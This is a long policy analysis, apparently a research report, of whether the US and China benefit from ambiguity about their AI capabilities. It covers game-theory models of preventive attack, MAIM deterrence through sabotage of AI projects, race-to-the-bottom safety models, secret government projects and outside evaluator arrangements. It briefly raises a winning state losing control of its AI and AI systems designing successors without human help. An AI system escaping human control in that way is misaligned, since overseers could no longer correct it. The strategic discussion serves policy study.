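| Chance that B ends up armed | 80% | 43% |
| Chance that A attacks | 25% | 40% |

Doubt nearly halves the chance that B is armed. But it makes an attack more likely, because the more aggressive opportunists now take the risk, and some of them attack an armed B that they would have left alone had they known. With these numbers, A still does better under ambiguity, whatever its type, and a normal B does about equally well either way. With other numbers, B can lose from ambiguity while A gains.

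Baliga and Sjöström also let A send a message before B decides whether to arm. In one equilibrium, only some of the opportunists demand inspections. Doves and hawks both send conciliatory messages, since both want B to stay unarmed and an inspection would not change what either intends to do. B therefore cannot tell from a conciliatory message whether A is a dove or a hawk, and it arms anyway if it thinks A is much more likely to be a hawk.

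The benefit to A depends on the price of weapons. If they are very expensive, B will not arm even under inspection, so A gains nothing by tolerating doubt. If they are very cheap, B will probably arm regardless. AI resembles the second case, at least for the United States and China. Both would build frontier models for commercial reasons even if no rival threatened them, so neither is likely to stop because the other already suspects it of having a secret one, though that suspicion might help protect its project.

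### When the capability is unfinished

In the model, B's programme produces either usable weapons or nothing. Baliga and Sjöström note that real programmes have several steps, and that a state that has completed only some of them may be open to pre-emptive attack. They left that problem for later work, but a simple calculation shows why it matters.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability u that the capability exists but is unfinished, in which case an attack would avert a loss L. It thinks there is a probability f that the capability is ready, in which case an attack would bring retaliation R. Otherwise there is nothing there to destroy. Attacking costs C in every case. An attack then pays if:

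uL > C + fR

Suppose u = 0.3, f = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 10. If retaliation would do harm R = 300, the attacker expects to gain 30 and lose 10 + 60 = 70, so it does not attack. If R is only 50, it expects to gain 30 and lose 20, so it attacks. The attacker is equally unsure about the capability in both cases, but its decision changes because a finished capability could do less harm in the second. The break-even point is R = 100.

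Doubt that would deter an attack on a suspected nuclear weapon could provoke one on a suspected AI breakthrough. A finished nuclear weapon can do enormous harm, so R is very high and even a small f deters. A finished AI model might design better weapons over several years, or speed up the research that leads to its successor, but it could not destroy a city on the day of an attack. It also needs chips to run on, and the attacker would be destroying those chips. A model that could break into power grids would let its owner retaliate, though the threat would probably be less frightening than a bomb. R is therefore low for AI, while L may look very large to a government that fears falling permanently behind.

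### Rivals that already have the bomb

That conclusion assumes that only the AI could retaliate. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, however advanced their AI is, so an open attack on either would be dangerous even if the attacker were certain that the target's AI was unfinished.

The calculation needs two changes to allow for this. A missile strike on data centres might bring the attacker a loss of 10 and a 10% chance of a war in which it would lose 1,000, for an expected loss of 110. With L still at 100, the strike would not be worthwhile at any value of u. Covert sabotage might bring a loss of 1 and a 10% chance of exposure, followed by retaliation that inflicts a loss of 50, for an expected loss of 6. Sabotage would only delay the project, so suppose it averts a loss of 40 instead of 100. It is then worthwhile if u is above 15%. These numbers are invented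 too, but they suggest that a nuclear arsenal protects an AI project much better against missiles than against saboteurs.

The result for missiles depends on the loss, L. If a government believed that a rival's AI would end its independence, it might put L at 1,000, and the strike would be worthwhile once u passed 11%. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let one nuclear power safely invade or disarm another, which gives reason to think that such a belief would be wrong.

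To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could make it harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or choosing its movements at random. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in.

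Fearon points to North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If wealth and population cannot overcome a small arsenal, the extra growth AI might bring should not overcome a large one. This argument is persuasive about conquest but less reassuring about other losses a government might fear, such as a rival reading its secret communications or dominating every important industry. Fearon also allows that AI could weaken present nuclear forces somewhat, and that the arms buildup needed to restore them would bring its own dangers.

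Leaders may not accept his argument, even if it is sound. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same volume, thinks stability depends less on how close anyone is to AGI than on what leaders believe about it. A president who wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive weapon next year has the same motive to attack as one who is right.

Mueller also explains why small attacks are harder to deter than large ones. An intelligence agency could corrupt software, damage a power connection or bribe an employee and might expect to escape blame, whereas nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously. Some attacks less severe than a missile strike would not bring a nuclear response, though neither side knows exactly where the threshold is. Mueller observes that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much, but those that require few resources can be tempting even when they are unlikely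 to succeed.

China might not want to attack at all. Mueller suggests that China could be content to follow the United States closely, believing it would be better at using AI. It would then have more reason to steal from American developers than to sabotage them, since it would benefit from their progress.

Hiding a facility makes it harder to hit, and Mueller lists concealment among the ways to persuade an attacker that an attack would fail. But he also wants states to reassure each other, and a government cannot hide its projects and use openness to calm a rival at the same time. Measures that protect an AI project without alarming anyone, such as backup capacity and better detection of intruders, avoid this problem. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, although AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate it when they seek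 investment.

### Threatening sabotage on purpose

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the original case for turning the temptation to sabotage into a system of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might dominate the rest, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore try to disable any project that seemed close to it. If every government expects this, none should dare to try to build superintelligence.

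The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already roughly in this situation. As precedents, they cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States, which seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. To make the arrangement more stable, they recommend that states agree on steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

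A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to strike first, merely because a rival is making progress in AI. The MAIM state therefore has to judge how much progress the rival has made, and its doubts directly affect whether it attacks.

Arnold's article for AI Frontiers describes two ways a state can misjudge a rival's AI progress. In a false positive, the state sees a breakthrough that hasn't happened and sabotages a harmless project, which may start a cycle of retaliation. In a false negative, it misses a real breakthrough and does nothing. Both mistakes are likely because the usual indicators of progress are weak. A state that acts on weaker evidence to avoid false negatives will also make more false positives.

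A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it, so a frightened government could not count on getting better information by waiting. Arnold imagines each side deciding to attack first because it expects the other to attack if it thinks a breakthrough is near. He also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. That would make sense for a government trying to avoid sabotage, but if its rival detected the lie, the rival would not trust any later reassurance.

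Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, doubts that the threats are believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with growing paranoia. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, there may never be a moment when one side is about to win everything.

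Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep pace with each other, collect better intelligence and make their societies harder to damage. His plan also includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities. If both countries hid their facilities well, each would know less about the other, which would work against the goal of better intelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the critics are mostly describing the dangers of a race to superintelligence, which would exist without MAIM. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments into sabotage even if nobody had a name for it. They add that MAIM does not require an identifiable attacker, since the risk of losing a project can deter its owner even if nobody knows who would destroy it. They propose acting when a large number of AI systems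 begin designing their successors without human help. They say most forecasts allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, enough time for rivals to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vagueness. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. The example is fair, but it concerns ambiguity about what would provoke a state to attack, whereas a state that hid its AI would create ambiguity about what it had. MAIM depends on rivals being able to see one another's projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily protected race would invite panic. Their theory therefore doesn't support copying Israel's silence with AI, and a government that tried might well be the first one its rivals target.

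Their reply is right that MAIM did not create the problem of poor information. It does less to answer Arnold, because a government that has prepared sabotage and announced that it will carry it out has more ways to act on a false alarm. The proposed inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce that risk, but they require cooperation, which is missing in the case that worries everyone.

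Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts rough numbers on the question. In Delaney, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he breaks MAIM into three claims and gives his own probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
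- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one person's estimates, but they illustrate how a policy that is fairly likely to slow a race could also carry a substantial risk of a much worse outcome. Delaney thinks a stable version would depend on verification, because a state that cannot confirm its rival's restraint will be tempted to break out in secret before the rival does.

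### Would knowing more make rivals safer?

Kreps thinks doubt is the main danger. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the riskiest period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far along their rivals are. She expects this period to last 15 to 30 years, and thinks it would be safer to get through it quickly and with enough openness for each side to follow the other's progress. Sharing test results and information about computing facilities would be enough, without anyone having to publish code.

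Kreps builds on what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma. When a state cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is meant for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the rival. She cites the early Cold War as evidence. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

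The Cuban missile crisis gives mixed support to the idea that secrecy provokes conflict. The Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret, and the crisis began in October 1962 when American aircraft photographed them. The secrecy made the discovery more alarming, but the two countries came close to war because the United States had learned the truth. Likewise, better intelligence showing that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI could provoke an attack that continued doubt would have postponed.

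Kreps also recommends combining speed with openness, but she admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. If both states respond by racing in secret, they get the speed without the openness. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that racing is itself the danger because it leads developers to neglect safety. He notes that outside testers now often get a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies once held some models back for many months. He adds that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do.

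Doubt can speed up a race without leading to an attack. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his long-range missiles, and American politicians warned of a "missile gap". Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but by then the United States had committed to a large missile programme. Better information would have helped both sides, since the Soviet Union ended up further behind than when it started bluffing.

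A mathematical model of AI development suggests the opposite. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

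Take two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither knows even its own capability, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the team that is behind will give up all safety to catch up. The leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows:

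leader's safety level = leader's capability − follower's capability

The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. A leader that is 0.1 ahead has a 90% chance of disaster.

The same equation shows when information helps. A leader that knows it is 0.8 ahead can be very careful, which cuts the risk to 20%. In a later model, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager find that revealing capabilities makes a race safer if the competitors turn out to be far apart and more dangerous if they turn out to be close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

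American and Chinese AI systems appear to be only months apart, so the race models suggest that perfect information could make both countries less careful. Kreps could still be right, because she is worried about a war that starts from a misunderstanding, while the disaster in the race models is an accident with the winner's AI. Greater openness could make such a war less likely and an accident more likely. Governments could reduce the risk of an accident by agreeing on safety standards along with openness, since information does harm in the race models only because each team remains free to cut corners.

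### When a state should show what it has

A government must decide whether to reveal a secret capability before it knows how rivals will react. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), an article by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, describes the tradeoff for hidden military capabilities. Revealing one may deter enemies or get a better bargain from them, but it also lets them look for countermeasures, which could make the capability less useful in a war. Green and Long expect states to reveal a capability when they have other ways to do the same job and the enemy could do little in response, and to hide one that is hard to replace and easy to counter.

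Their evidence comes from the later Cold War. The United States let the Soviet Union see some of its ability to hunt missile submarines but hid its methods for disrupting Soviet nuclear command. A Soviet engineer who learned how such a method worked might have been able to fix the weakness it exploited.

An unreported software flaw is an extreme case of a capability worth hiding, because a single update can remove it. A model's general skill at finding flaws is easier to reveal. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level, attackers and defenders learned that the model was formidable without learning how to stop it. A government could likewise announce that it had such a model without disclosing the flaws it had found. Its rivals might then fear for their networks, giving the government some of the deterrence that Green and Long have in mind.

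A model that seemed likely to produce a decisive lead would be riskier to announce. Rivals could not remove the threat by fixing their own systems, so they might try to copy the model, sabotage it or build their own faster. Keeping the model secret would avoid provoking them for as long as the secret lasted, but it would not deter anyone.

Whether doubt deters or provokes may depend on the rival. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a country with two possible enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other to strike first if the country is growing strong. Staying ambiguous about its strength can be the country's best choice, depending on how aggressive the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

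A medium-sized country developing military AI could easily be in that position, needing to frighten a hostile neighbour without alarming a great power. The United States and China are less likely to be. Their nuclear weapons already deter anyone who might attack them for being weak, so doubt about their AI adds little protection, but it can still worry a rival that thinks they are about to become much stronger.

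## Whether an ambiguous AI posture could last

A government that wanted rivals to stay unsure about its AI could try at least three postures:

- Open sales: companies sell AI to the world, while the state conceals its strongest model and its military uses of AI.
- Shared silence: the state neither confirms nor denies that it has crossed a named line of capability, and rivals who know that it has keep quiet too.
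- A closed project: the government takes the country's whole frontier effort into a secret programme.

The table compares each posture with the six conditions behind Israel's opacity.

| Condition | Open sales | Shared silence | Closed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A recognisable line | Not needed | Essential, but a company may cross it publicly first | Not needed |
| 2. A partner who prefers silence | The companies, while the contracts pay | Allied governments, perhaps | Few, since allies would want access |
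| 3. Costs of acknowledgement | Low, because rivals already assume it | High if it brings calls for sanctions or sabotage | Low once Congress has voted the money |
| 4. Rivals who gain from silence | Some, because they can still test and copy public models | Yes, if exposure would force them to act | Almost none |
| 5. Censorship | Only for the state's own work | For everyone who knows, in every country that knows | For a whole industry |
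| 6. A small workforce | Possible for the hidden part | Difficult at a commercial developer | A few hundred researchers, plus builders, suppliers and guards |

### Selling AI and hiding the best model

The United States could adopt the posture of open sales without changing much. The Defense Department has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a way for the department to hide what such work produces, the Special Access Program, which is a set of security rules for its most sensitive technology. The secretary of defense can "waive" the usual reporting for a programme, so that only four people on each congressional defence and intelligence committee learn of it: the chair, the senior member of the other party and two staff.

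The companies would gain from silence because they would keep their customers. A rival would gain a little too, since it could go on buying, testing and copying the public models. It would probably assume that better ones existed. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Few people in Beijing would therefore be surprised if an American official admitted that a secret military model existed, though the details might still be a surprise.

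Governments already maintain a similar ambiguity about cyberweapons. In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Journalists later traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. Britain announced in 2013 that it was building an offensive cyber force, and in 2016 American officials confirmed that they were attacking the Islamic State's networks. Governments admitted to having such weapons within a few years but have stayed silent about particular operations for much longer. Their tools have been harder to protect. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that specialists attributed to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had fixed the most important flaw the tools exploited a month earlier, but many users had not installed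 the update, and that May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers in some 150 countries.

If a state used a secret AI model, someone would eventually notice what it did, as the antivirus company noticed Stuxnet, so the state would have to choose between using the model and keeping it secret. Rivals would also catch up. Suppose the American government hid a model three to seven months ahead of the best public one, and Chinese models stayed four to eight months behind American releases. If everyone improved at the same rate, Chinese developers would need 7 to 15 months to match the hidden model, or less if they were hiding a better model themselves.

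The government could keep the posture going by replacing each secret model before rivals matched it. Open sales could therefore continue for many years, even though no single lead lasted that long. But each model would stay secret only briefly, and each new one would bring another group of employees who knew about it. Military uses might stay hidden longest, perhaps for a decade or more, because a rival cannot discover them by testing a product.

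### Why a rival might keep the secret

Rivals have kept each other's secrets before, although shared silence, the posture closest to Israel's, sounds the least likely because it depends on a rival's help. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in the Korean War, flying MiG-15s with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian over the radio. Moscow hid their role, and Washington knew about it but did not expose it.

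The political scientist Austin Carson explains this behaviour in *Secret Wars* (2018) by arguing that a leader may hide a rival's secret because exposing it would create pressure to act. If Washington had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, Congress and the public would have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union, but the president wanted to keep the war inside Korea. Each government could also read the other's silence as a sign that it wanted to limit the fighting.

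In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Allison Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken a rule instead of strengthening it. If a government reveals that one country is secretly building a bomb, others may conclude that the rule against doing so is failing and start their own programmes. Kissinger's wish in 1969 to keep Israel's bomb from becoming an established international fact fits this argument.

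Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) adds that a government may stay quiet about evidence to protect the spy or satellite that found it. The government can share the evidence and still protect its source by going to an international body that keeps secrets. In February 1993, for example, the IAEA's board looked at American satellite photographs of a suspected North Korean waste site in a closed session.

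The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a secret can last when rivals are reluctant to expose it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons work, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. The cover was plausible because, as Daley notes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials publicly raised their suspicions the next year, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, partly because a public accusation might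 have wrecked arms control talks and weakened him at home. Soviet scientists kept working on the weapons during these private exchanges, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Shared silence about AI could start the same way. Suppose American intelligence learned that a Chinese laboratory had secretly built a model at OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack. Announcing this would bring demands for sanctions or sabotage, and a president who had spent the year improving relations with Xi Jinping might prefer to say nothing. Beijing could also have reason to stay silent if it discovered a secret American model. Mazarr writes that, by most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and a Chinese government that exposed an American breakthrough would be telling its own officials that such a moment had arrived.

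So rivals might well want to stay quiet, but it is much less clear that they could. Two governments held nearly all the evidence about the pilots in Korea, whereas evidence about AI is spread among companies, outside testers, legislators and journalists. Governments also disagree internally about what to reveal. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* links the American chip restrictions of November 2026 to divisions within the Trump administration. Officials who wanted tighter restrictions could use evidence about a secret Chinese model to argue for them. The same administration publicly accused China of a nuclear test based on two faint seismic signals, so it isn't always reluctant to expose a rival.

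A company might also end the ambiguity by announcing what its model can do. Once OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, the US government had no reason to be ambiguous about whether any American model had. The Chinese government could still refuse to say whether a Chinese model had. But if Chinese open-weight models kept to the lag that AISI measured in hacking ability, anyone could download one at the Critical level in less than a year, and that would end the ambiguity about China too.

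Silence might last longer about a capability that companies have no commercial reason to advertise. The ability to design a new pathogen, for example, would win a model few extra customers. A government that admitted to building such a model for its own laboratories would invite accusations of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and a rival with a similar model would risk the same accusations if it complained. This situation would be closer to Israel's third and fourth conditions than anything in cybersecurity is. But developers publish the results of biological tests in their system cards, so they might routinely reveal that a model had gained the capability. The silence could conceivably last several years, but one defector or one accident could end it.

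### Proposals for a closed American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a closed project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade and that states which had it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". He expected the US government to take charge once officials understood this, and to move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site. He also thought a clear lead would give the United States time to make the system safe. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

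Harris and Harris, the brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. Some of the national security specialists they interviewed described a scenario in which a developer comes close to superintelligence and China copies what it needs, sabotages the developer in a way it can deny, and gives the stolen work to Chinese companies to finish. Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no lead until its developers are secure.

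They recommend building a new data centre with security designed in from the start. Existing data centres depend on components from China, which Chinese agencies could use for spying or sabotage, and moving production of these parts to the United States would take years. They also want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no individual or small group could use the system unchecked. The project would also run intelligence operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. This would undermine Israel's fourth condition, since a country whose project was disrupted would have little reason to stay quiet about who did it.

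Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that such a race defeats itself. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rivals who believed this, they argue, would keep up by copying the American project's results if they could spy on it. If they couldn't, they would have a strong reason to attack before it finished.

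Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a US project to build superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would not be racing against them. Rivals might not realise how close the project was to succeeding, but Katzke and Futerman think its energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal this. Or rivals might expect to win the race themselves, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Even the winner would risk losing control of the system. If it kept control, the few people who commanded the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

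This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner because it uses his own premise. The choice between theft and attack is less stark than they make it, though. A spy might learn that the project was going well but not get enough to copy it, which would frighten the rival without helping it catch up. Against a nuclear power, sabotage is also more likely than an open attack. And they concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make a project harder to spot.

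They propose instead that both countries hold back. They argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite weak verification might be enough.

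The result depends heavily on the 2. If W is what a country gets by racing alone, holding back is better when:

p > 1 ÷ (11 − W)

If W is 9, a government has to be more than 50% sure of its rival's restraint. If W is 10 or more, no amount of confidence is enough, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set W low because they think the winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Aschenbrenner would presumably set it well above 10. Secrecy reduces p, a government's confidence in its rival's restraint, because neither country can see whether the other is holding back inside a closed project.

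Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage has less reason to accept either argument. A government might still close its AI effort just to prevent theft. It would then have to decide whether the theft of its methods would do more harm than losing customers, researchers and speed.

### How long a closed project could stay secret

A state can keep the important parts of a project secret after admitting that it exists, as the United States did with stealth aircraft. In August 1980 the defense secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the country could build aircraft that were hard to detect with radar. The first F-117 flew the following June. The Air Force based the aircraft at a remote airfield in Nevada and flew them mostly at night. When one crashed in California in 1986, guards sealed off the site. The Air Force did not acknowledge the aircraft until November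 1988. Outsiders knew enough to speculate, but a popular plastic model of the supposed aircraft had the wrong shape.

For seven years, the Air Force hid a working aircraft whose basic technology the government had already announced. The Air Force had advantages that an AI project would lack. Stealth aircraft had no civilian market, so no company was selling a slightly worse version. Lockheed was used to secret work and had one customer for the aircraft. Knowing the physics didn't help rivals much either. Lockheed's engineers relied on equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962, yet Soviet industry did not produce an equivalent aircraft.

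An American AI project probably could not hide its existence for even a year. Congress would have to fund it, well-known companies would stop announcing models, and hundreds of researchers would stop appearing in public. Foreign developers would gain customers and would readily explain why. The government could then acknowledge the project and keep its results secret, as it did with stealth aircraft, without adopting Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons.

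For one to three years, rivals might remain unsure how capable the project's best model is. This rough estimate assumes that they would steal something or rediscover the main methods within that time. Rapid automation of research could lengthen the period by widening the project's lead. China might keep a closed project hidden for longer, because it has more control over its press, companies and researchers. But its leading developers win foreign users by publishing their models' weights, and others would notice if they suddenly stopped.

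### Reassuring rivals without revealing too much

A government with a powerful secret model may want to convince rivals that it won't use the model to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this demonstrating restraint. They say promises alone would achieve little, because a government that means to dominate others has more reason than a peaceful one to sound reassuring until it is ready.

Spending money to prove sincerity has the same weakness. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a government that would leave its rivals alone and 100 to one that plans to dominate them. Both would pay 5 to seem peaceful, but only the aggressive one would pay 50. For a signal to be useful, a government must lose more if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked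 a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They admit that Washington is very unlikely to agree to this today, and that a country with powerful AI might find the loss trivial.

The United States would reassure rivals most completely by proving that no American AI could help to dominate another country. Rivals would have to believe that the models they knew about were harmless and that there were no others. A government that sells AI openly while hiding its best model cannot truthfully tell them that there are no others.

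Smaller steps are more realistic. Patell and Guest suggest that the Defense Department could stop using waived programmes for weapons that come out of AI research, and promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression. They acknowledge that these steps might alert rivals that the weapons were coming. A government could reduce that risk by taking them before it had anything to hide. Complete reassurance may be unnecessary, because rivals are unsure whether AI could bring dominance, whether the United States will achieve it and whether it would abuse it.

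Deterrence also gives a government a reason to disclose more. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 specialists, who ranked a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI as the most important priority in AI security. Under such a strategy, a government has to tell others what they must not steal or sabotage. It could protect a secret project with a general warning covering all its data centres, but it could not threaten a special penalty for attacking a project it refused to discuss.

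### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

American developers made several commitments to openness in September 2026 and have since carried out some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model shortly before its release, whereas some of the most serious risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Apollo argues that final tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators working inside a company could also see a hidden lead while it still existed.

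Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work under these terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing what it covers. A rival would learn from such an objection that Anthropic was withholding something.

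OpenAI has moved more slowly. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI also fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

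Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The accord had few firm dates until officials and the companies met on 3 December to set some. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by the January date to review compliance.

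In its statement about that meeting, the White House offered an unusual reassurance by repeating the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Now that the government has commented on this capability, refusing to comment on the next one will reveal more than it would have before.

These arrangements make it harder for a company to hide a model from everyone outside it, but they are much less of an obstacle to a government. The companies made the commitments, choose their evaluators and can still withhold some information. Nothing in the accord's published milestones gives an auditor access to a classified military programme, and open sales could continue under all of these arrangements.

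### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that only the American one calls the subject "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

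Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives two accounts of the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rabin and Warnke settled the Phantom sale with a similar mismatch, but both could expect to notice an Israeli test, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing can see whether a human approved the other's military decisions.

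The incident channel could make shared silence slightly easier. A government that discovered a rival's dangerous model could raise it privately, as Britain and the United States did with Gorbachev, and avoid the public pressure that Carson describes. But the channel is for incidents, and the September agreement does not require either country to tell the other about its best model.

A stronger agreement would require advance notice of large training runs. Daley thinks both countries might accept this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, since each would then value being warned more than being able to surprise the other. A country that expected a lasting advantage would lose by giving notice, so an agreement would appeal least to a government with an especially alarming secret.
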